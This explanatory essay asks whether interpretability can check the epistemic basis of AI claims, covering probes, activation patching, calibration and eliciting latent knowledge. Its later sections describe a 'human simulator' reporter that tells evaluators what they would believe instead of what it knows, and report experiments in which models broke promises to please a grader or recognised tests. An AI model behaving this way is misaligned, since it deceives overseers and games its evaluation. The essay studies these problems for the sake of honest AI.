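# Whether interpretability can verify the epistemic basis of AI systems' claims

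## What it means to check the basis of a claim

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies which numbers a trained model computes while it processes a text, and how those numbers lead to its output. Large language models, which are behind today's chatbots, need this kind of study because nobody wrote their behaviour down as rules. Developers design the training procedure, but training sets the model's billions of numbers, so developers cannot simply look up how the model answers a question about medicine or law. Good answers do not show how the model produced them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that two models with identical behaviour may carry out radically different computations. One of the two may rely on a brittle shortcut.

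A claim's epistemic basis is the information and processing that led the model to make it, and how well these support it. Researchers would like to know whether they can find that basis by examining the model's internals, since it bears on whether to trust the claim.

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot for the maximum daily dose of a medicine, and the model answers that it is 40 mg. The model could have produced this same answer in several ways. It may have recalled the figure from the official label, which appeared many times in its training text. It may have copied the figure from a leaflet in the prompt (the text that the model receives). It may have multiplied 0.5 mg per kilogram by a patient's weight of 80 kilograms. The nurse may have added "it's 40, isn't it?", and the model repeated that figure. Or the model may have no information about this medicine and have answered 40 because that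 is a typical number for tablets of that sort.

Four questions come apart here:

- Is the claim true? The regulator's label settles this without any look at the model.
- Does the model hold it? A model that repeats the nurse's 40 might give 30 to anyone who asked without a hint. (What it would take for a model to believe anything is itself in dispute.)
- What produced it? This asks for the actual history of this answer on this occasion.
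- Is that a reliable way of getting such things right? Copying from an official leaflet usually is, and guessing a typical number is not.

A system would be verifiably knowledgeable if people could check that its claims are true, that it holds them, and that it holds them on a reliable basis. A true claim doesn't always have a reliable basis, since a guess can be right, and a normally reliable source can produce a false claim, as when a leaflet contains a misprint. Checking the basis matters when nobody has checked the answer yet. A nurse who can read the answer on the label doesn't need to know how the system reached it.

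### Causes, reasons and luck

A cause of a belief need not be a reason for it, so an investigator who has found out what produced the 40 may not have found a justification for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* illustrates this with a case from Alvin Plantinga. Someone suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops a cup of tea and scalds a leg, and so comes to believe that the leg hurts. The belief that they see Sylvia helped to cause the belief that their leg hurts, but it is not evidence for it.

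Conversely, a person can have excellent reasons for a belief but hold it for other ones. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), Ingrid ignores strong evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then comes to believe it because a black cat crosses the street. A model is in the same position if it bases its answer of 40 on the nurse's hint, even if it learned the correct label in training.

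Hints are a tricky case because a nurse's remark may be decent evidence, since nurses know doses. To find out whether the model relied on the remark for that reason or would have agreed with any number, one can change the hint to 400 and ask again. If the model agrees to 400, its agreement did not depend on the dose being correct. Philosophers have a related notion called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a general requirement on knowledge, but it still works well for exposing a bad basis.

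Kevin McCain uses this kind of test to define what it is to hold a belief for a reason. Roughly, the reasons must directly cause the belief and be enough to sustain it if one switches off every other direct cause. Experimenters can hardly ever do this with a person, but they routinely do something close to it with neural networks, which makes McCain's definition unusually practical here. The fit is imperfect because McCain counts only direct causes, and whatever a leaflet contributes to an answer passes through dozens of intermediate steps inside the model.

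A belief can be properly based on a good reason and still be true only by luck. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) imagined a man, Smith, with strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it is hard to call it knowledge.

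In the medicine version, the prompt contains a genuine label, but for another product whose name differs by one letter. The model copies the maximum of 40 mg from it, and the medicine the nurse asked about happens to have the same maximum. The claim is true only by luck, even though the figure came from an official label and models copy figures from labels accurately. If the two maximums had differed, the nurse would have received the wrong one, and an investigator who checked only that the figure was copied from an official label would have approved the answer.

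Philosophers responded to Gettier partly by examining the link between belief and fact more closely. In 1967, Alvin Goldman proposed that knowledge is true belief with an appropriate cause. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he left it to science to discover which causal mechanisms reliably yield true beliefs and so count as appropriate. Interpretability could be read as an attempt to discover such mechanisms in AI systems. Goldman's later view, reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) adopts this view for AI, holding that a system that doesn't understand truth can still produce justified outputs if it reliably tracks truth.

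In the look-alike label example, the model copied from a label in the prompt without matching the product's name. This process counts as reliable if we describe it only as "copying from a label in the prompt", but not once we add that the model didn't match the name. Anyone certifying the basis of the claim therefore has to describe the process in enough detail to show whether the model compared the names.

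A wrong explanation does not by itself show that a model's correct answer was lucky, because the model may have reached 40 mg by a sound process and described that process badly. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) treats cases where a model acts correctly but explains the action incorrectly as epistemic luck of the kind Gettier described. Only evidence about the process itself can distinguish a lucky answer from a sound one with a bad explanation.

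### Which kind of knowledge

How much someone must inspect depends on how they define knowledge. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) review five definitions from philosophy and adapt each to language models. Applied to the dose, these definitions require quite different evidence.

| Knowledge as | What it takes | What to inspect in the dose case |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | The claim is true and the model believes it | The label, the model's confidence in 40 mg, and its answers to connected questions |
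| Justified true belief | The model also has a justification | The grounds that the answer actually rests on, and whether they support it |
| A state of its own kind (*sui generis*) | Knowledge is basic, and no list of simpler conditions defines it | Some internal mark that sets what the model knows apart from what it merely outputs |
| Intellectual virtue | The true belief comes from a competence at reaching the truth | The process behind the answer, and whether competence or chance explains its success |
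| Predictive success | The belief supports correct predictions | Performance on tasks where the dose matters, such as flagging a 50 mg prescription |

In the version for true belief, Fierro and colleagues first count a model as believing a proposition if it assigns the proposition high confidence. They then add a stronger notion, following the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, who holds that a belief exists only within a system of related beliefs and that a guess is not a belief. In this sense, a model that believes the maximum daily dose is 40 mg should also reject a daily dose of 60 mg and accept one of 20 mg. Checking for this catches many guesses, but it would not catch a model that adopted the nurse's figure and then reasoned from it consistently.

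An examiner can check much of what true belief and predictive success require with questions and answers alone. Justified true belief and the virtue account are harder to check because both depend on how the model arrived at the particular answer, so looking inside the model could add most there. If knowledge has no simpler parts, as the *sui generis* view holds, the examiner can't reach a verdict by combining separate findings about truth, confidence and process, and would have to hope that the model itself represents the difference between knowing and not knowing.

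### What there is to look at inside a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers, often thousands long) for each token in the prompt, then passes the vectors through a series of layers, usually several dozen.

A layer has two main parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it scores the tokens so far for relevance and brings over a blend of their information, weighted by score. The MLP then processes each position separately. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), attention brings "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge", and an MLP combines the two into the idea of the Golden Gate Bridge.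 MLPs also seem to play a large part in retrieving facts.

Both parts add their results to the vector that is already there. This running vector, one for each position, is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and writes to it. If $h_0$ is the starting vector, then after layer $\ell$ the residual stream is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

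where $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ stand for what the two parts of layer $k$ wrote. (The formula leaves out some rescaling between the steps.) After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. If "40" comes next, the model appends it to the text and starts again for the token after that.

A model's weights are numbers set during training, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations, which include the residual stream at each layer, are numbers it computes afresh for each text. What the model learned about a medicine in training is stored in its weights, whereas anything a leaflet in the prompt contributes exists only in the activations.

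The model's internal computation should therefore differ depending on where the 40 came from, even though the output is the same. If the model copied the figure from the leaflet or the nurse's hint, attention must have carried information from that text to the position of the answer. If it recalled the figure, the weights must have supplied it after the model processed the medicine's name. Because every component adds to the same stream, researchers can at least try to estimate how much each one contributed to the output "40". This is harder when a model writes pages of reasoning before it answers. Most methods for tracing a computation, according to Barez and colleagues, account for a single token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to summarise.

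### Reading and intervening

Researchers can read a model's activations, which means recording them and looking for patterns. The most common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations. For example, researchers could run a model on thousands of questions, some with a leaflet in the prompt and some without, and train a probe to tell from the activations whether the answer came from a document.

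A successful probe shows that information is present in the model's computation, but not that the model uses it. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) points out that a representation can correlate with a property the model never draws on. In the dose case, a probe might detect that a leaflet is in the prompt while the model ignores the leaflet and recalls the dose from training. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) also warns against confusing what an observer can decode with how the model works, and connects this confusion with a wider tendency of interpretability research to produce false positives.

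The other method is to intervene by changing an internal state and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Activation patching is the standard way to do this. In the dose example, a researcher would run the model on two prompts that differ only in the leaflet's figure, 40 in one and 30 in the other. The researcher would then repeat the first run, but overwrite the activations at one layer and position with those from the second. If the answer changes from 40 to 30, that state was carrying the leaflet's figure to the answer. Repeating the swap at every layer and position maps the figure's route through the model.

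If the answer stays at 40, the state may play no part, or the model may also recall 40 from training and so give the same answer without it. Even a route that passes the test may be one of several. "The model took this from the leaflet" is a causal claim, and researchers should say exactly which causal quantity they have measured before making it, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues. All of this requires access to the model's internals, which people outside the company that runs a closed model rarely have.

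Experiments suggest that different bases leave different traces. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) begins with the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model that continues with "Sweden" may know where she was born, or may merely assume that people with Swedish-sounding names come from Sweden. Earlier studies of fact recall had selected prompts by whether the model completed them correctly. Of 1,209 such prompts in one widely used set, Saynova and colleagues found 510 where the model probably relied on such a shortcut, and 365 about subjects so obscure that it had probably not memorised the fact.

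They therefore built separate collections for two older open models, GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 (in two sizes). Answers that changed when they rephrased the question counted as guesses. Confident answers about invented people counted as shortcuts if the name or wording contained a telltale cue. Confident, correct answers about well-known subjects, with no such cue, counted as recall. They also collected ordinary text that did not call for a factual answer. They then applied causal tracing, a form of patching, in which they scrambled the model's representation of the subject's name, restored one internal state at a time, and measured how much of the answer's original probability returned.

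In GPT-2 XL, recall depended on MLPs in the middle layers at the last token of the name. For guesses, late layers at the end of the prompt mattered more. When the researchers pooled guesses, shortcuts and recall in roughly equal parts, the average result looked like recall, although two thirds of the answers were guesses or shortcuts. A small classifier given only the tracing results identified the right collection out of four 72 to 78 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25 percent by chance.

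That is well above guessing but well below the accuracy a nurse would need. It may also overstate how well the method works, because the shortcut cases all concerned invented people and the recall cases well-known subjects, so the classifier may partly have detected whether the model had encountered the name before. Even a perfect classifier would only show whether the model used recall or a shortcut. To find out whether recall gives correct maximum doses, for this model and for medicines as obscure as the one in question, someone has to compare the model's answers with the medicines' labels.

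## What testing from the outside can establish

Perhaps people should judge AI systems by checking their answers instead of their internals. Most people who rely on a thermometer could not explain how it works, but they trust it because it has agreed with other thermometers. Patients trust an experienced doctor for much the same reason, without knowing what goes on in the doctor's head. If reliabilism is right, and a belief is justified when a reliable process produces it, then a long record of correct doses might be all a nurse needs to trust the dose an AI system gives.

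### The case for a track record

Philosophers developed this argument for computer simulations. Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know every element of it that bears on whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque if that person, given their nature, could never know all of those elements. A climate simulation runs through more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime, and so does a language model when it answers a question. If people had to check every step to be justified in believing a result, they could never be justified in believing a climate simulation or a language model.

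In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) drop the demand for a survey. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow an example from Goldman. One good espresso may be luck, but if a reliable machine made it, the next cup will probably be good too.

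Traditional reliabilists do not ask how anyone knows that the machine is reliable. Durán and Formanek do, and they list four sources of evidence:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models agree
- the history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own

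None of these requires anyone to follow the computation step by step. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the view to machine learning and argues that seeing the mechanism may not justify anything. Its example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 ID photos to separate people convicted of or wanted for crimes from people with no convictions. The network's AUROC was 0.954, which means that, given one random photo from each group, it would rate the convicted or wanted person as more "criminal" about 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Durán holds that this does not justify believing that a person is a criminal, and that pointing to the internal functions behind the verdict would be circular.

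That seems right, but the example is just as much a problem for relying on track records, since the network had an excellent one. Durán accepts this and treats reliability as a tendency to get things right across an appropriate range of cases, rather than past accuracy alone. Scientific standards and expert scrutiny have to support the claim that a system is reliable in this sense. Durán also allows that someone who examined the network might argue that it ignored everything scientifically relevant to crime. Looking inside could then expose a bad basis, even if it could not certify a good one without help from outside.

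### Calibration

Testers can keep a record of a model's confidence as well as its answers. A model is calibrated if the statements it makes with 90 percent confidence turn out true 90 percent of the time, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester groups the answers by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that were correct, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

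$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share correct and $\text{conf}_b$ is the average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about maximum doses:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.10 |
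| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.09. The model is overconfident when it sounds sure and underconfident when it sounds unsure.

A low ECE would help the nurse decide when to look up the label, but it can also make a model look better than it is. This model got 75 answers right and 25 wrong. If it had given 75 percent confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero, but its confidence would not have helped the nurse find the wrong answers. Errors in confidence can also cancel out within a group, for instance if the model is overconfident about rare medicines and underconfident about common ones.

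Developers can reward a model for stating its real confidence by using a proper scoring rule. The best known, the Brier score, is a penalty of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. For a forecaster who is 70 percent sure, the expected penalty is $0.7(1-p)^2 + 0.3p^2$, which is lowest, at 0.21, when $p$ is 0.7. Claiming 90 percent raises it to 0.25. But neither the Brier score nor ECE can be computed without knowing which statements were true.

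### Where the answer key ends

AI systems can have very good track records. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to a day or so. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without human hints, gave the correct final answer to 49. But each problem had to have a known solution that was easy to verify, and the organisers advised physicists to publish important results directly instead of contributing them. The score is therefore strong evidence of how the model performs on calculations of this kind, and only indirect evidence of how it would perform on problems that nobody has solved.

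Even a known answer can be wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to re-examine answers by GPT-5.6-Sol, another OpenAI model, that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong. For the three benchmarks built from public exercises and exams, the physicists reviewed 152 of these answers and attributed four to model error. They attributed the other 148 to faults in the question, the answer key or the grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key had $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is the same quantity.

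The correction made the model look better, but an audit like this cannot find every mistake. On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues audited only questions on which every attempt had been marked wrong. If a wrong answer had matched an error in the key, it would have been marked correct and the question would not have been audited.

When testers cannot answer a question themselves, they have to extrapolate from the model's performance on questions they can answer. This is safe if the model handles both kinds of question in the same way, which its score doesn't show. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray. Such a classifier can score well without detecting the disease, as long as the test images come from the same hospitals.

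### The honest reporter and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a version of this problem that more testing of the same kind would not solve. The problem is how to train a model to report what it knows when the people asking cannot check. In the paper's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the forecast video shows a diamond that is no longer there. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering.

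The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on situations simple enough for humans to be sure of the answer. At least two quite different reporters would do perfectly in this training:

- An honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, finds where the predictor represents the diamond's location and puts that into words.
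- A human simulator takes the predicted video, works out what a person watching it would believe, and gives that as the answer.

The honest reporter and the simulator give the same answers throughout training, so they have the same loss, the error score that training reduces. They would also have the same calibration error if they stated the same confidence. When the tampering is too clever for a person to spot, the honest reporter answers that the diamond is gone, and the simulator answers that it is safe. If the people who label the training data sometimes make mistakes, the simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces those mistakes.

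Better examiners help up to a point. A trusted person could tamper with the vault and label the results using knowledge that an onlooker would lack. But a reporter could still pass by simulating an onlooker who checks for every trick a person could think of. If AI assistants taught the examiners more science, the reporter could simulate the best-informed examiner. Each improvement is useful because it widens the range of answers that tests can check, but tests still can't show what the reporter does when the predictor has information beyond that range.

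Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a proposal as soon as they find one plausible way for it to fail. Their counterexamples show that training could produce a simulator, but not how often it would.

### A theorem about a weather reporter

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formulate the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their main example, an AI system receives weather reports and answers questions about the weather. Each report gives the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, which are observable variables because the system has direct access to them. Whether the sun was shining is a latent variable. It is not in the report, but it affects the readings, so the system may be able to infer it. The variables that matter for eliciting knowledge are those that are latent for the people asking, because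 their feedback cannot depend directly on something they don't observe.

An answer is honest, on their definition, if it is the system's own best guess. Write $Y$ for the sunshine, $o$ for the report, and $M^A$ for the system's internal model of how the weather works. The answer $y$ is honest if, for every alternative $y'$,

$$\Pr\nolimits_{M^A}(Y=y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_{M^A}(Y=y' \mid o).$$

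If the system's model assigns cloud a probability of 0.8 and sunshine 0.2 on a sunny day, the honest answer is "cloudy", even though the truthful answer is "sunny".

A system is robustly capable if its answers score as high as possible on its training objective under every change in conditions. Suppose the wind gauge jams at zero and the system learns about the fault. If the objective rewards correct answers about the actual wind, a robustly capable system stops repeating the gauge's reading and infers the wind from the other readings.

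Friedl and colleagues first prove that, under certain technical conditions, if the observations determine the answer, a sufficiently capable system's best guess is always correct. Its honest answers are then exactly the true ones, which suggests that developers could train for honesty by rewarding true answers.

Extending the weather example shows how that can fail. During training, someone at the weather station records whether the sun is shining, so the evaluator (the person or program that marks the answers) is always right. Later the system serves stations where nobody does this, and an evaluator would have only the temperature to go on. One of these stations has a hot day, but its rainfall and wind readings make cloud more likely. The honest answer is "cloudy", but a system that has learned to match the evaluator answers "sunny", because that is what an evaluator who saw only the temperature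 would guess.

The proof compares two ways of scoring an answer. The first gives a point if the answer is the value of $Y$ that the evidence makes most likely, and the second gives a point if it matches the evaluator's verdict. While the evaluator makes no mistakes, the same answers earn full marks on both. A system that matches the evaluator under all conditions is optimal in training by either score, so a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable systems may produce it. At the new stations, this system gives the evaluator's wrong guess.

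According to the theorem, an indifferent strategy may therefore produce a simulator instead of an honest system if the evaluator is perfect in training but would err under some other conditions.

A companion theorem covers evaluators who already make mistakes during training. If the system can predict those mistakes from what it observes, every robustly capable system is a simulator, because matching the evaluator scores higher than giving its own best guess. Unpredictable mistakes need not have this effect. The faulty physics benchmarks suggest that perfect marking is hard to achieve, though they do not show that a model could have predicted the errors in the answer keys.

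### How far the theorem reaches

Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. Their theorem would hold whether training produced a simulator nearly always or almost never, so it doesn't quantify the risk.

The theorem also depends on indifference. The paper calls a strategy indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Training methods usually favour some solutions over others that score equally well, which researchers call inductive bias. The summary is somewhat stronger than the theorem, because the theorem would not apply if developers had good grounds for believing that this bias rules out simulators, even if all their feedback still concerned behaviour.

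Nobody has shown that the bias is this helpful. Christiano and colleagues consider whether developers could create a helpful bias by penalising complexity. This might favour an honest reporter, which only has to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, over a simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But if the predictor works with atoms where people think of diamonds, the translation could be more complex than the model of human reasoning. They are more hopeful about penalising computation time, since an honest reporter can reuse work that the predictor has already done. This would fail if simulating a person took little enough computation.

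Højmark and colleagues provide some evidence about what training does in practice. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The researchers further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and company leaders who prefer completing the task. The researchers then gave the models a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

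The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9 percent when they described one that rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so what the documents said about the grader affected behavior much more later in training. This makes the simulator harder to dismiss as a purely theoretical worry. It does not show that chatbots simulate their judges when asked about medicines, because keeping a promise in a coding task differs from answering a factual question, and developers normally add safety training before a release.

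The experiment also suggests a stronger outside test, which is to change what the model believes about its grader. Until someone does this, a model that follows its grader looks the same as one that does what its developers want. The same method could work on the weather reporter, even if no one knows whether the sun shone. If its answer changes when its belief about what the evaluator thinks changes, it is tracking the evaluator. This is close to changing the nurse's hint from 40 to 400, except that the testers must be able to retrain the model. The method can also fail if the model realises it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues found cases in which a model recognised the conflict as a test and sided with the user or the developer for that reason.

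Building systems without goals would not avoid the problem. Friedl and colleagues write about agents, but they state that their results also apply to non-agentic systems, such as the proposed Scientist AI. The argument assumes only that a system has learned to produce the answers an evaluator would approve, not that it wants to deceive anyone.

Training that uses internal states might help more. The theorem assumes that feedback depends only on what developers can observe, and that they cannot observe the system's beliefs. If developers could read from the activations that the system's best guess was cloud, they could penalise the answer "sunny" even at the stations with no observer, where they don't know what the weather was. Friedl and colleagues mention feedback from interpretability as future work but offer no solution.

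Christiano and colleagues had already considered a related use of internal states, in which training penalises a reporter for relying on late stages of the predictor's computation. A simulator seems to need the finished video, whereas an honest reporter can answer once the predictor has computed where the diamond is. Their counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor can then determine early that people will believe the diamond is safe, and only later whether it is stolen, so the penalty favours the simulator.

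A probe that read the system's best guess directly would avoid that problem. But researchers usually train probes on statements they already know to be true or false. For those statements, the truth matches what a well-informed person would believe, so the probe could learn to detect either one.

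## Reading from a model's activations whether it treats a statement as true

A truth probe's score is meant to show whether a model treats a statement as true. If these scores were reliable, an examiner could tell if a model that told a nurse "40 mg" internally treated that figure as false. Building a probe requires only access to the model's internals and a list of statements that people already know to be true or false.

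### Building a truth probe

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, built probes for medical answers, which is close to the nurse's problem. Their procedure is typical:

1. Collect labelled statements. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with its correct answer and with one wrong option.
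2. Record activations. They showed the model each question and answer, asked whether the answer was medically correct, and saved the activations at the last token of the prompt, at every second layer.
3. Fit a classifier to the activations from 400 of the questions.
4. Test it on the other 100 questions, and separately on medical specialties left out of its training.

The simplest classifier for step 3 uses a difference of means, a method that Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, introduced for finding truth directions. Let $\mu_T$ be the average activation over the true statements and $\mu_F$ the average over the false ones. The truth direction is $\theta = \mu_T - \mu_F$, and a new activation $h$ gets the score

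$$s(h) = \theta \cdot \left(h - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_T + \mu_F)\right),$$

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. A positive score puts the statement on the true side. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the method works the same way with two:

| Statement | Label | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin relieves pain | true | (3, 1) | 3 |
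| Insulin lowers blood sugar | true | (5, 3) | 7 |
| Insulin raises blood sugar | false | (1, 2) | −4 |
| Antibiotics kill viruses | false | (1, 4) | −6 |

Here $\mu_T$ is (4, 2) and $\mu_F$ is (1, 3), so $\theta$ is (3, −1) and the midpoint between the averages is (2.5, 2.5). If the statement about the 40 mg dose has the activation (4, 4), its score is 3 × 1.5 − 1 × 1.5 = 3, and the probe classifies it as true.

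Logistic regression, which Mishra and colleagues mainly used, instead searches for the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that best reproduce the labels. Its output lies between 0 and 1:

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

With $y=1$ for true statements and $y=0$ for false ones, training minimises

$$-\sum_i \bigl[y_i\log p(h_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(h_i))\bigr] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The last term penalises large weights. Without it, the weights would grow without limit, because the four points are cleanly separated, and push every output towards 0 or 1. If training settled on $w=(3,-1)$ and $b=-5$, the dose statement would get 0.95. The procedure does not guarantee that 95 percent of statements with this score are true, even though the score looks like a probability.

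*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) includes other classifiers, such as support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest margin, and small neural networks. Mishra and colleagues found that a small network's AUROC was only about 0.04 higher than logistic regression's, so a single direction captures most of what their probes could find.

### How well probes work on medical answers

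Mishra and colleagues' probes reached an average AUROC of 0.775 on the 100 held-out questions, across four open models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.49, no better than guessing, so the fitting procedure alone does not explain the result. Training on seven specialties and testing on eight others lowered the AUROC by only 0.03.

Changing the exam lowered the probes' scores far more. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, the same probes scored between 0.52 and 0.60, barely better than guessing. Rewriting 100 of these questions in MedQA's format made no difference. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the way examiners wrote the wrong options caused the drop, though they inferred this by elimination and did not test it. On a third exam set, scores fell by 0.12. The nurse's question does not come from an exam, so it is hard to predict which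 of these results would apply.

Probes can also score well by picking up wording. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) therefore compares published probes with a floor, the accuracy a classifier can reach from the text alone. On Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons, a classifier that counted short strings of letters and words reached 97 to 99 percent, so a high probe score there means little. But when Garg trained the text classifier on number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy was 49 percent, while the published probes reached 97 percent, covering 94 percent of the distance between the floor and a perfect score. Success on such a different topic is much better evidence that a probe has found something related to truth. It doesn't show that the probe will handle every other change, since *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports early-layer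 probes that got negated statements almost exactly backwards.

### Searching for truth without labels

All these probes are trained on correct answers supplied by people, so they can't be trained directly on questions that people can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to remove the need for labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, which holds whatever the right answer is.

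Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-no question into two texts, $x^+$, which ends in "Yes", and $x^-$, which ends in "No". The model processes both. Researchers then subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts, so that the probe doesn't simply detect the last word. Finally they fit a probe $p$ to minimise, averaged over all questions,

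$$\underbrace{\bigl[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\bigr]^2}_{\text{consistency}}+\underbrace{\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by returning 0.5 for everything, and the confidence term penalises this. Probabilities of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while probabilities of 0.5 for both give a loss of 0.25.

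Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2 percent accurate. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option, were 67.2 percent accurate, and logistic regression trained with labels was 83.7 percent accurate. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but CCS on the same model's activations did not get worse. CCS seemed to recover information that the output no longer showed.

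Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss does not single out truth. For any yes-no property $h$ of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe with $p(x^+)=h$ and $p(x^-)=1-h$ achieves a perfect loss. The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. Which property a probe finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS works only if knowledge is the most prominent thing left after the subtraction.

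Often it was not. Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. CCS and two other unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the probes had instead learned which word was there. In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on reviews and gave her opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion. (They may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.)

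If the nurse who suggests 40 mg took Alice's place, CCS could end up detecting agreement with the nurse, which would make the probe a human simulator. Representing what various people believe helps a model predict human text, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so adding more consistency rules would not obviously help. Labels keep the probe from detecting Alice's opinion or the bananas, but they record what people know, and Farquhar and colleagues note that there is no well-defined procedure for labelling what the model knows.

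### Why models separate true from false

Training mainly rewards a language model for predicting the next token. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models learn to represent truth because false statements tend to occur together, so tracking whether a text has been accurate so far helps a model predict what comes next slightly better. The paper reports that, in a collection of news articles annotated for which events had certainly happened or not, two events from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict.

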